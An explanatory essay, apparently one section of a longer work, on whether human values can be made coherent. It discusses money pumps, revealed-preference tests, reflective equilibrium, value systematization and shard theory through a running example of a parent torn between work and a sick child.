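# Can human values be made coherent, or is conflict between them built into the brain?

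## What it means for values to be coherent

People care about many things at once, and looking after one often means neglecting another. A parent may have to give a presentation on the morning her child wakes with a fever. She wants to be both at work and at home, and whichever she picks, she will feel that she has let somebody down. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have studied situations like hers, and they disagree about the cause. Some think that people's values would fit together if people thought harder about them, while others think that the conflict will remain however long anyone thinks.

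The parent faces a value conflict, meaning that serving one value requires serving another less. Her reasoning need not be at fault. Suppose she has a fairly settled sense of how sick her child must be for her to miss work, so she goes in when the child has a cold and stays home for a high fever. She may be miserable about each decision and still trade off work and caring for her child the same way every time.

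Incoherence, by contrast, is a set of preferences or choices that no single ranking of the options could produce. The parent would show it if she missed an important presentation on Monday to sit with a child who had a slight cold, then left the same child with a high fever on Thursday to attend a routine meeting. If nothing else differed between the two days, no fixed ranking yields both choices, because she put the child first on the day when the child's need was smaller and the work mattered more. Her feelings are a poor guide to whether her choices are coherent, since people can agonize over consistent choices and feel untroubled by contradictory ones.

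### Values, desires and preferences

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and treats as a reason across many situations. This breadth distinguishes a value such as honesty, which matters at work, in sport and at home, from a rule about one kind of occasion. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) adds that values involve emotion and serve as standards for judging actions and people. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of people who value independence, who become emotionally aroused when something threatens it and despair when they cannot protect it.

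A desire is a current motivation towards or away from something, whether or not the person endorses it. At nine in the evening, the parent may want to ignore both the child and the slides and watch television, without thinking that television matters more than either.

A preference ranks one option against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts this with words like "good" or "desired", which evaluate one thing by itself. A parent can value both her work and her child without having yet formed a preference between attending a meeting and staying home when the child has a fever.

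Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of mental process, System 1 and System 2. According to *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022), most models treat System 1 as automatic, nonconscious, effortless and fast, and System 2 as controlled, conscious, effortful and slow. The labels refer to kinds of process, not to two places in the brain. The parent's conflict may sometimes be a clash between the two, with a quick urge to go to the crying child opposing a slow calculation about her career. But she could also feel the conflict entirely within slow deliberation, with reasons on each side.

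### One ranking of the options

Decision theorists require a single ranking to be complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person prefers one of them or holds them equally good. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Ordinary people get by without full completeness. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four, and pluralists hold that some pairs of options have no ranking.

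Transitivity can fail for reasons that have little to do with values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker may call every neighbouring pair equally good because she cannot taste the difference, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

Other failures come directly from value conflict. Say the parent is choosing among three jobs and cares about pay, time at home and how interesting the work is. On pay she ranks them A, B, C; on time at home B, C, A; on interest C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent by itself. But if she compares the jobs in pairs and takes whichever wins on two of the three counts, she will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a circle. If she instead scored each job on each consideration and added up the scores, no circle could arise, because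 the totals can always be ranked from highest to lowest. Her three concerns conflict just as much under either method, but only the pairwise method makes her preferences incoherent.

She may not find a better rule that uses only the three orderings, without scores. According to the entry on preferences, Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining such partial rankings can meet four plausible conditions and also always produce a complete and transitive overall ranking. Value conflict can therefore lead to incoherence, though it is not itself incoherence.

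Whether coherence also requires stability over time is more debatable. A ranking is stable if the person would give the same one next month. But people's rankings shift as their beliefs and tastes change. A woman who preferred travel before her child was born and evenings at home afterwards has changed her mind without contradicting herself. In *What is the "Social" in "Social Coherence?"*, the philosopher Patricia Marino (2018) warns against confusing coherence with "consistency through time", because any moral change would then look like an error. Still, anyone who tests for coherence by watching a series of choices must assume that the ranking held steady throughout.

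When a ranking is complete and transitive, economists can usually summarize it in a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. If the parent prefers a day at home to a half day at work, and a half day to a full one, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking. So do 300, 20 and −5, because only the order matters. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody could measure such quantities accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* points out that people will laugh if you ask how many units of happiness a banana would bring them, but they can tell you whether they would prefer it to an apple. Later theorists, including John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gave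 meaning to the size of the gaps between the numbers by having people rank gambles, but they too derived the numbers from preferences.

A utility function therefore describes a ranking. Someone can have one without calculating, being selfish, aiming at pleasure, or having anything like the numbers in her brain. Neuroscientists who claim to have found such a scale in the brain need separate evidence for that claim.

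A ranking can be coherent even if no utility function represents it. With a finite set of options, a ranking is coherent exactly when a utility function can represent it, according to the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. But a parent might refuse to accept even the slightest loss to her child's health for any amount of professional success, and consider success only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* calls this kind of ranking lexicographic. When both goods vary continuously, no standard utility function can represent it, although the ranking is complete and transitive.

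### A test with numbers

Economists have a precise test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), for whether a series of choices could have come from one stable ranking. For example, someone buys bread and cheese in two different weeks, and the prices change in between. Each pair of numbers gives bread first and cheese second.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Bundle passed over | Cost |
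|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | x = (2, 4) | 10 | y = (4, 2) | 8 |
| (2, 1) | y = (4, 2) | 10 | x = (2, 4) | 8 |

In the first week the shopper pays 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 for x. She could have bought y for 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more bread and cheese. If she prefers more food to less, her choice shows that she strictly prefers x to y. In the second week she pays 10 for y when x would have cost only 8, which by the same reasoning shows that she strictly prefers y to x. No utility function can represent both preferences, because it would have to give x both a higher and a lower number than y.

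A change in what she buys doesn't by itself make her choices inconsistent. If she had bought (6, 2) in the first week and (2, 6) in the second, again for 10 each time, her basket would have changed much more. But she would have been buying more of whichever good was cheaper. In each week the other week's basket would have cost 14, which was beyond her budget, so we couldn't infer from either purchase that she ranks one basket above the other.

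The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers longer series of choices. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. Choices satisfy GARP if they contain no chain in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. GARP is important because of a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous and increasing utility function fits all of them. The function has to be increasing, meaning that the shopper prefers more to less, because otherwise any set of purchases would fit a shopper who was indifferent between all bundles.

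The test doesn't require money either. If the parent has ten free hours a week to divide between school events and work projects, the hours each one takes serve as prices. Suppose an event takes one hour and a project takes two. If she attends two events and finishes four projects, her choice matches the shopper's first choice. Guzmán and colleagues used lives instead of goods and applied the test to moral judgements about a war.

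Passing the test shows only that a single ranking could have produced the choices, not that one did. A person who always gave work absolute priority over her child would pass without ever weighing anything. Whether someone fails can depend on how the observer describes the options. The entry on preferences gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there is also an orange. She has reversed her preference if her options are described as "apple" and "nothing", but not if one of them is described as "taking the last piece of fruit".

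### Coherence in moral judgement

This freedom to redescribe the options is a problem in ethics too. Marino holds that people have several values that do not reduce to one, and that conflict among them is not a sign of bad reasoning. She takes coherence to mean finding principled compromises and judging similar cases alike unless they differ in a morally significant way. A person falls short of that standard if she calls a tax policy unfair when it is described in terms of exemptions, but fair when the same policy is described in terms of benefits.

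Marino's standard seems to leave open which differences are significant. A review of Marino's *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone who sincerely believes that a lie on Tuesday differs morally from a lie on Wednesday. As long as she applies the distinction consistently, the standard seems to give nobody grounds to object. Marino replies that such oddities will seldom arise in practice, because people have to argue for the distinctions they draw, and that every account of coherence rests on some assumption about which differences matter. The second reply seems right, and it holds for GARP as much as for ethics, because a charge of incoherence always presupposes some view about when two options are the same.

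*Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) describes a stricter standard, on which a moral theory must be consistent and also cover its whole subject systematically and without gaps. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick judged practical reason by a similar standard. He thought that utilitarianism and rational egoism were each coherent, but he found no higher principle to settle conflicts between them, so he concluded that practical reason as a whole was not coherent. A person whose choices all fit a single ranking may still fall short of Sidgwick's standard, because she may have no theory of why that ranking is the right one.

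A weaker notion of coherence applies to rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes the philosopher Ruth Marcus's proposal that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. The parent's two duties pass this test because she could fulfil both in a world where children never fell ill on weekdays. The entry concedes that this is little comfort to someone living in the actual world. Other pairs of principles fail even Marcus's test. Marino's book mentions a person who believes that we should provide equally for all children and also that we should provide more for our own. These two principles would conflict in any world that contained other people's children.

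Coherence in this sense applies within one person and doesn't require agreement between people. Two friends may disagree about whether to lie for a third because one always puts honesty above loyalty and the other does the reverse, yet neither contradicts herself. Coherent values also need not be good. Marino observes that defenders of slavery in the American South may have been perfectly consistent.

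### Three questions and three views

Are human values coherent now? If not, could people make them coherent, and would they lose anything worth having if they did? Experiments on choice provide evidence about whether values are coherent now, but even if they are not, reflection or training might make them more so. Finding out whether people can become more coherent requires observing people who try. Whether the change would be worth making is partly an ethical question, so experiments alone cannot settle it.

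People who say that conflict is "built into" the brain may mean at least three different things. One is that conflict is present by default. Guzmán and colleagues think that natural selection produced separate mental systems for dealing with kin, allies and trading partners, so a friend and a sibling who both need help can set off different intuitions about what is right. But a default may be easy to change, just as people who start out illiterate can learn to read.

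People who say that conflict is built into the brain may instead mean that it is hard to change. The psychologist Joshua Greene has proposed that the thought of harming a bystander sets off an emotional alarm. Guzmán and colleagues, who reject much of his account, describe the alarm's commands as "by design, difficult to override". Even if Greene is right, difficulty is a matter of degree, and a reaction that doesn't change after an afternoon's reflection may change with ten years of practice.

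In the strongest sense, conflict is built in if nobody could remove it without removing the values themselves. The parent could stop feeling torn if she stopped caring about her work or her child, but she would hardly call that a solution. Evidence for one of these senses is not evidence for the others, so it takes several more steps to get from evolved defaults to permanent conflict.

Three views dominate the debate. The first is that most of the disorder in people's values comes from ignorance, haste and lack of thought, and that people could reach coherent values through idealization, which means working out what they would value after more information, reflection or experience. The second is that values conflict because the brain learns and evaluates in several partly independent ways, and that reflection can manage the resulting disagreements but cannot eliminate them. The third is value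 pluralism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines as the view that there are many different moral values. The lecture *Pluralism and Coherence* attributes this view to Isaiah Berlin, who believed in real values that conflict "noncontingently". A pluralist of this kind would say that the parent who feels torn has understood her situation correctly.

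## The view that reflection can make human values coherent

People who believe that reflection can make values coherent think that incoherent preferences work against the person who has them, and that she can notice this and repair them while keeping most of what she cares about. They do not claim that anybody's values are coherent already. The philosophers London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, recall a distinction that John Dewey and James Tufts drew in 1936. Some people know what they ought to do and fail to do it, like a parent who decides to stay with her feverish child and then goes to the office. Others do not know how to reconcile two things that they value, like a parent who cannot decide whether to stay or go. The view is about the second kind of problem, which requires thinking rather than willpower.

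### The money pump

The parent who compared three jobs in pairs prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she has job C and a recruiter charges her 1 unit of money for each switch. She prefers B to C, so she pays 1 unit to move to B. She prefers A to B, so she pays another unit to move to A. She prefers C to A, so she pays a third unit to move back to C. She now has the job she started with and is 3 units poorer. Since she still prefers B to C, the recruiter can start again.

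Philosophers call this a money pump. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a corrupt dean and a new recruit in 1955. The dean has contracts for a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit puts prestige first when the salaries differ by $500, but pay first when they differ by $1,000. The recruit therefore prefers the full professorship to the associate, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full, even though the way of weighing prestige against pay seems sensible. After paying three $20 bribes to swap contracts, the recruit holds the original contract again and has lost $60.

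If the parent knows all of the recruiter's offers in advance, she can avoid the trap by reasoning backwards from the last one. At that point she would have job A and would pay to move to C. Accepting A at the second offer would therefore leave her in C with 3 units less than she started with, and she would rather stay in B. So she accepts the first switch and refuses the second, having paid 1 unit for a job she prefers to her old one.

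Gustafsson gets around this by changing the order of the offers. The recruiter begins by asking for 1 unit to leave the parent in job C and go away. If she refuses, he offers her A for free. If she refuses that as well, he offers her B for free, and then he has no more offers. She reasons backwards again. At the last offer she would take B over C. At the second she is therefore really choosing between A and B, and would take A. At the first she is choosing between A and keeping C with 1 unit less. As long as she prefers C to A by more than that 1 unit, she pays. Yet she could have kept C for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson does not fault her for paying, which makes sense given what she wants. He faults her preferences, because they are the reason she can't count on herself to refuse the later offers. (He builds a similar case against leaving options unranked, which pluralists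 contest.)

She could say that "job C, after paying for what I could have had for free" is a different and worse outcome than "job C with 1 unit less". Gustafsson answers that if people may split outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices will count as irrational. He would treat two outcomes as different only if a rational person may care about the difference. She could instead make a plan and stick to it. According to *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), nobody can exploit a person who is resolute in this way, although rationality does not require people to be resolute. A parent with cyclic preferences could therefore keep them without losing her savings.

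Real money pumps also seem to be rare. Someone who pays for a round trip to Paris ends up where she began, but she may have wanted to see Paris. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on why people who reject objective moral truth should bother with ethics, suspects that most people would gain more money and influence by practising public speaking than by making their preferences consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a pressure towards coherence on any mind with preferences, but says this pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". The money pump argument therefore gives people a reason to become more coherent, but it doesn't show that they will.

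### Does an incoherent person lose anything?

The researcher Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the view that arguments for coherence imply a push towards pursuing goals in advanced AI. But she has also raised a deeper objection to the money pump. The parent paid for each switch because she thought the new job was worth the money. If losing 3 units is a reason to reform her preferences, the three improvements she bought may be an equally good reason to keep them. Grace imagines someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to this person, it is worth both one apple and two. By stringing such exchanges together, the person can reach almost any price for almost anything. They could conclude just as well that they ought to become less coherent as that they ought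 to become more so, because they have no single standpoint from which to add up their gains and losses.

The best reply is that Grace's chain of comparisons assumes transitivity. Getting from "the loaf equals $2" and "$2 equals an apple" to "the loaf equals an apple" requires the person's comparisons to carry over from one pair to the next, and cyclic preferences do not. The parent's three switches therefore cannot show that she is indifferent to losing 3 units. She can compare her current position with her position three switches ago, and she would rather have job C with the money than without it. Nothing else she cares about favours the poorer version. Grace grants that slightly incoherent people do not regard everything as equally good, and her impression is that people become more coherent over time.

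So the parent has a reason to get out of the circle, but the reply doesn't establish which of her three preferences she should give up. Carlsmith thinks giving up any of them may hurt. His main example comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The version below uses small numbers, and any score above zero means a life worth living.

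| World | Who exists | Wellbeing of each person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10, and 1,000 others | 101 for the 10, 1 for the others |
| Z | the same 1,010 as in A+ | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because all ten original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people exist, their total wellbeing rises from 2,010 to 3,030, and they share it equally. Yet many people would choose A over Z, since nobody in Z has more than a barely good life. Philosophers call the claim that Z is better than A the repugnant conclusion. Someone who wants to avoid it has to reject one of the first two judgements or accept circular preferences, with A+ preferred to A, Z to A+, and A to Z. As Carlsmith puts it, "Coherence isn't free". That person may well care more about each of the three judgements than about what they would lose to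 a money pump.

Other circles can be broken with less sacrifice. A prizewinner might be offered five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five ordinary plates. She prefers the fifteen to the five lovely plates because spares are useful, and the ordinary plates to the fifteen because their average quality is higher. But she prefers the lovely plates to the ordinary ones. Her preferences form a circle because nobody can keep every feature of a situation in mind, and each pair drew her attention to a different feature. Once she notices that the fifteen include five plates nicer than any of the ordinary ones, she will probably drop her preference for the ordinary set and miss nothing. Noticing such things is useful, so it can become a habit. The hopeful view of reflection depends on how much human incoherence resembles the plates case rather than the populations case.

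Another of Carlsmith's arguments for transitivity doesn't involve money. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She can choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives her an apple on heads and a pear on tails. The second gives her an orange on heads and grapes on tails. She prefers the first gamble however the coin lands. If the prizes in the second gamble are switched, she still has an even chance of each, so she ought to value it as she did before. But she now gets grapes instead of an apple on heads, and an orange instead of a pear on tails, so she prefers the second gamble however the coin lands. She can't prefer each gamble to the other, so the problem with her preferences among fruits also affects her preferences among gambles. Carlsmith admits that she could just pick one, but her preferences would no longer be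 guiding her choice.

### What reflection has to work with

Philosophers have a method for making a set of judgements coherent. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of logic by checking them against the particular inferences they accept, and justify particular inferences by checking them against the rules. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with the judgements about cases that she is most confident in and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she trusts less, and continues until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

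Carlsmith discusses a familiar puzzle that shows how this works. Most people would say that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy such a suit when the money could save a child far away. Many also see no morally significant difference between the two cases. These three claims cannot all be true. Someone who answers that distance is the difference has to test that answer on other cases, such as one where she could save a child on another continent by pressing a button beside her. If she thinks it would be wrong not to press it, distance was the wrong answer. She might then try the idea that emergencies make special demands, or decide that she owes distant children more than she had thought. Whatever she settles on, her judgements will be more consistent than when she began.

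She can't avoid this work by saying she doesn't much mind being inconsistent. Carlsmith points out that nobody can both give everyone equal consideration and be especially helpful to friends. When a friend and a stranger need the same hour of her time, a person who claims both policies can follow at most one.

Two people could each reach reflective equilibrium and still disagree. But in *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. By his definition, a fully rational person has the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires more coherent and unified. He held that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. When people argue about what someone has reason to do, he thought, they assume that they are discussing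 the same subject and that good arguments would lead them to agree. If fully rational people would not converge, then on Smith's account moral reasons do not exist.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied idealization to the question of what a very powerful AI should do on humanity's behalf. He proposed that it should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, but only where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The proposal assumes that people's wishes would fit together better after enough thought, even if their present wishes aren't coherent. Whether idealization leads to one answer, even for one person, is disputed.

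One proposal is that, if there is no moral truth for reflection to discover, people's preferences about their own preferences drive them to revise their values. A smoker, for example, wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. The parent with three jobs might wish that she put time at home first. If she acts on that wish and lets time at home decide whenever her concerns disagree, she ranks the jobs B, C, A, and her preferences no longer form a circle. She may then form new preferences about what she should care about and change again, repeating the process until she no longer wants to change anything.

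This makes it harder to say what she really wants, since the answer depends on higher-level preferences that may themselves conflict. She might also wish she were more ambitious, and which wish she acts on first could affect where she ends up. Carlsmith is suspicious of appeals to "values on reflection". He thinks the people who make them often assume that a coherent ranking already exists, hidden "like the tree inside a seed", and only needs working out. If no fact settles where reflection should lead, it could lead anywhere, and the person would have to call the result right.

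This worry has a partial answer. If the parent's preferences don't settle exactly how many evenings at home are worth a promotion, several rankings represent her about equally well, and she doesn't need to find the one true ranking among them. But this only helps if the rankings are close together. It doesn't help with the population example, where the difference between choosing A and choosing Z is large.

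### Turning many values into fewer

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) suggests how values could become more coherent without anyone intending it. He wrote about how AI systems might acquire dangerous goals, but he based his model on people. In value systematization, a person comes to see her earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. Scientists do the same with beliefs, as when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

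One of Ngo's examples is a person whose many separate concerns about harm to nature turn into an identity as an environmentalist. In a version with invented details, a girl hates the litter on her local beach, loves the otters in the river, and is upset when the council fells old trees. She can't work out from these concerns what to do if the otters are eating a rare fish, or if one diseased oak threatens a whole wood. In her twenties she learns some ecology and comes to care about the health of ecosystems. She now minds the litter because it kills seabirds, and values the otters and the trees for their role in the ecosystem. She decides that the diseased oak should come down, and she also forms opinions about things she had never considered, such as peat bogs. But if the diseased oak is the one she climbed as a child, that is no reason to spare it under her new value.

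Ngo describes the trade-off as one between simplicity and conservatism, his term for keeping the values one already has. He regards utilitarianism as the clearest case of people choosing simplicity. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may conclude that it matters only for its effects, and begin to lie when lying is useful. Extending concern beyond oneself and one's neighbours is a milder example. Ngo observes that people feel little urge to simplify their values outside morality, and that hardly anyone tries to systematize their taste in food.

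Readers of Ngo's essay asked why anyone would make the change. One commenter argued that a person who cares about the beach, the otters and the trees has no reason to start caring about ecosystems instead. She might use the health of ecosystems as a rule of thumb, but she would keep checking it against the things she really cares about. Ngo replied that the older values are often too vague to check against. A person who values honesty may have no settled view of what counts as a lie, or of what to do when honesty conflicts with another of her rules. He also mentioned people who think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, wrong to push a man into its path, and irrelevant whether one uses a lever or one's hands, and who therefore have to change at least one of these views.

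The commenter answered that people who face such conflicts do not freeze, but hesitate and then act on the stronger value. That is true, but acting on the stronger feeling each time does not make a person coherent, because different descriptions of the same choice can stir different feelings. Another commenter made the better argument against Ngo that a person can settle a clash between two rules by adding an exception for certain kinds of cases. Expert chess players seem to learn this way, adding detail and exceptions to their rules as they improve. Values could therefore become more coherent by becoming more complicated, and the environmentalist could keep an exception for her oak.

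Ngo said in the comments that some people systematize their values much more than others who are equally intelligent. One commenter replied that he doubted many self-described hardcore utilitarians had really done so. They looked to him more like people in whom a somewhat confused verbal part fights with other parts and sometimes suppresses them. A second commenter compared a person's written principles to a map and her values to the territory. If she follows the map where it is wrong, she will probably feel bad, because her old values are still there.

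Both sides offered impressions rather than data. Feeling bad is also weak evidence, since people can agonize over consistent choices. Better evidence would be how self-described utilitarians act when nobody has asked them about their principles. If they give to strangers as their theory requires, they have changed more than the way they talk, but if they only talk about giving, the commenters are right about them.

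Ngo wrote in the same exchange that it is desirable neither to systematize one's values fully nor to conserve them fully, and that finding the right amount of systematization would take a theory of the mind and of morality that nobody has yet. He also described how systematization can remove a value altogether. If a person brings all but one of her values under a single broad one, the remaining value looks complicated by comparison, and she may drop it. She would then be more coherent because she had given up something she cared about.

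### Finding an option that is better on both counts

London and Mohseni propose a way to reduce conflict without anyone giving up a value or even ranking one above another. They observe that an option such as "share the orange" covers many ways of sharing it. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each sees only a choice between splitting it and fighting over it. When they look more closely, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can share the orange in a way that gives both what they wanted. London and Mohseni call this closer look value refinement, because people are working out what their commitments mean in a particular situation.

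London and Mohseni's basic theorem is that a person should expect to gain from refining the option she currently likes best, if refining it uses no resources. They assume that her present estimate of the option's value equals the estimate she expects to have, on average, after refining it, and that she thinks the different versions of the option might differ in value. Suppose an option has two equally likely versions, one worth 4 and one worth 10. Before she can tell them apart, the option is worth 7 to her. Afterwards, she can choose the version worth 10. They conclude that people should refine their options before trying to maximize value.

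The theorem about dilemmas extends this to two values at once. The parent with the feverish child might score her options like this, where higher is better.

| Option | Work | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Give the presentation | 8 | 5 |
| Cancel it | 4 | 7 |

Presenting is better for her work and cancelling is better for her child, so she seems to need an exchange rate between the two scores. If the child's score counts twice as much as the score for work, the options tie, because 8 + 2 × 5 and 4 + 2 × 7 both equal 18. She should present if the child's score counts for less than that, and cancel if it counts for more. But she may not know the rate. She may even think it wrong to set one, as some followers of Kant do when the rate would treat a person's worth as exchangeable for something else.

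Now she considers two ways to give the presentation, at the office or by video from home while the child sleeps.

| Option | Work | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Present by video from home | 9 | 8 |
| Present at the office | 7 | 2 |
| Cancel | 4 | 7 |

The clients were going to join by video anyway, and skipping the commute gives her time to rehearse. Cancelling is worse for the child than presenting from home, because she would spend the afternoon on the phone rearranging everything. The two ways of presenting still average 8 for work and 5 for the child. But presenting from home has the highest score in both columns, so it is the best option at every exchange rate, and she does not have to choose a rate.

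According to the theorem, refinement has a better than zero chance of finding an option like this if the results that the person considers possible include a whole region, not just isolated points, in which one refined option beats all the others on both values. London and Mohseni call this a mild condition that fails only when a person is certain that no such option exists. Sometimes people are right to be certain of this. If the parent has ten free hours and cares only about how many go to work and how many to her child, no way of dividing them will give her more of both, because every hour she gives to one she takes from the other.

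Even where the condition holds, refinement may not help. Suppose the video link is poor, so that presenting from home scores 5 for work and 8 for the child, while presenting at the office scores 11 and 2. The averages are the same as before. She can rule out cancelling, because presenting from home is better for both work and the child. But the office is now best for work and home is best for the child, so she still needs an exchange rate between the two. The theorem guarantees only that the chance of success is above zero, which could mean one in a million, and it does not establish how often refinement resolves real dilemmas.

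Thinking also takes time, and London and Mohseni show that a person should stop refining when the next round is likely to gain her less than the time is worth. If successive rounds would gain her 4, 2 and 1, and each takes time worth 1.5, she should refine twice, for a net gain of 3, and then act. A parent with a sick child and a meeting at nine may have time for only one round.

When refinement succeeds, it resolves the choice, but the person still has several values. The parent still cares about both work and her child, with no rate at which to trade one for the other, and she will face her old choice again if the clients insist next month on meeting in person. London and Mohseni take their results to favour pluralism over the idea that a single utility function should govern choice, because the results show that someone with several irreducible values need not be paralysed by them. Their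 theorem supports the claim that reflection can remove many conflicts, but not the stronger claim that it would leave people with one ranking.

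## The view that value conflict comes with the machinery that produces values

However well the parent refines her options, she still has two values and no fixed rate of exchange between them. Some researchers in psychology, neuroscience and AI think that any human mind will end up this way, because of how people acquire values in the first place. Few of them set out the whole argument, but it has four premises:

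1. People learn their values through several processes, which respond to different signals.
2. The brain has no protected store that keeps a fixed set of values safe from later learning.
3. When two values conflict, the situation determines which one wins, and not an objective that they share.
4. Anyone who tries to reform her values has to use the same processes that produced them.

They conclude that a person with fully coherent values would need a different kind of mind.

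The parent's history illustrates this view. She picks up her crying child partly because doing so has stopped the crying before. She finishes her slides on time partly because managers have praised her for it. She thinks she ought to be both a devoted mother and a reliable colleague because she grew up hearing people admire both. She learned these things at different times and in different ways, and no one ever checked that they fit together.

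### Many tests and no total

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces this variety to natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter, poisonous berry has an advantage over one that swallows it and dies. The bitter taste substitutes for natural selection by stopping the animal before it takes the fatal action. Heylighen calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Selectors that evolved later tend to work at a greater distance. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while imagining the pain lets it avoid the bush.

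Any one selector makes mistakes. A taste for sweetness, for example, favours some poisonous fruit. Evolution has compensated by adding more selectors, but Heylighen stresses that it never added a mechanism to sum their results into a single score. Hunger, fear, attachment and a sense of fairness each respond to part of a situation. When they favour different actions, people decide through something like an inner discussion, which Heylighen places in conscious thought.

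He also argues that nobody could calculate a complete utility function for real decisions. A shopper comparing two products on 24 criteria would have to put a number on elegance, then decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times as much. This is a good reason to doubt that people choose by calculating, but a ranking can be coherent without anyone calculating it. A shopper who could not state any of her weights might still make purchases that satisfy GARP. Heylighen's selectors also all spread by helping organisms survive and reproduce, so they should agree much of the time. His account supports the claim that conflict is present by default, but he does not argue that it is permanent, and his account does not require it to be.

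### Values that depend on the situation

Shard theory describes how a single lifetime could produce a similar variety. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, summarizes it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Suppose someone tells a joke and her friend smiles. The smile is rewarding, so her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After many such events she has a "shard" of friendship, an influence on her decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which she learned it. According to Pope and Turner, human values consist of such influences.

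On this theory, the parent might promise on Friday afternoon, surrounded by colleagues, to finish a report over the weekend, and then spend the weekend with her child and never open the report. This would happen because different shards are active in the office and at home. If she never noticed the pattern, she could keep making such promises for years.

In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DragonGod thinks that no human or other animal is strongly coherent, and that strong coherence may be "anti-natural" for intelligent systems. A strongly coherent system, in DragonGod's sense, has goals that never change and chooses whatever action best serves one fixed utility function. One piece of evidence is that mammals seem to care about play, friendship and love for their own sake. These values presumably evolved because they helped animals reproduce, yet reproduction did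 not become animals' only goal.

DragonGod calls all this low-confidence speculation, but the description of humans seems right. It has less bearing on coherence than it appears to, because strong coherence requires much more than preferences that fit a single ranking. A person with such a ranking can value love, play and friendship, and her ranking can change when she has a child. She could therefore fall far short of strong coherence without contradicting herself.

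A commenter on DragonGod's essay expected that as people with shards learn more, their shards will interfere with one another less, and people will resolve the inconsistencies they notice in matters they care about. Turner has expressed a similar view, treating utility as a measuring stick that can help someone who cares about both dogs and diamonds avoid wasting resources that could have brought more of either. Such a person uses it when it helps and doesn't come to care about utility instead of dogs.

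It is uncertain how well shard theory fits real brains. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. Its emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, in which animals learn to respond to particular cues. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less tied to particular contexts. For example, if the parent learns from a doctor that her child has a weak heart, she may change how she behaves at work, at home and in the playground that same day, without learning a new response in each place.

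Shard theory is also hard to test directly, because a person's shards should depend on exactly which rewards she has received. One suggestion is to test its assumptions instead. The theory would fail if brains turned out not to learn by reinforcement, that is, by repeating what has led to reward. But many other theories share that assumption, so confirming it would give shard theory little support.

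### Values learned from other people

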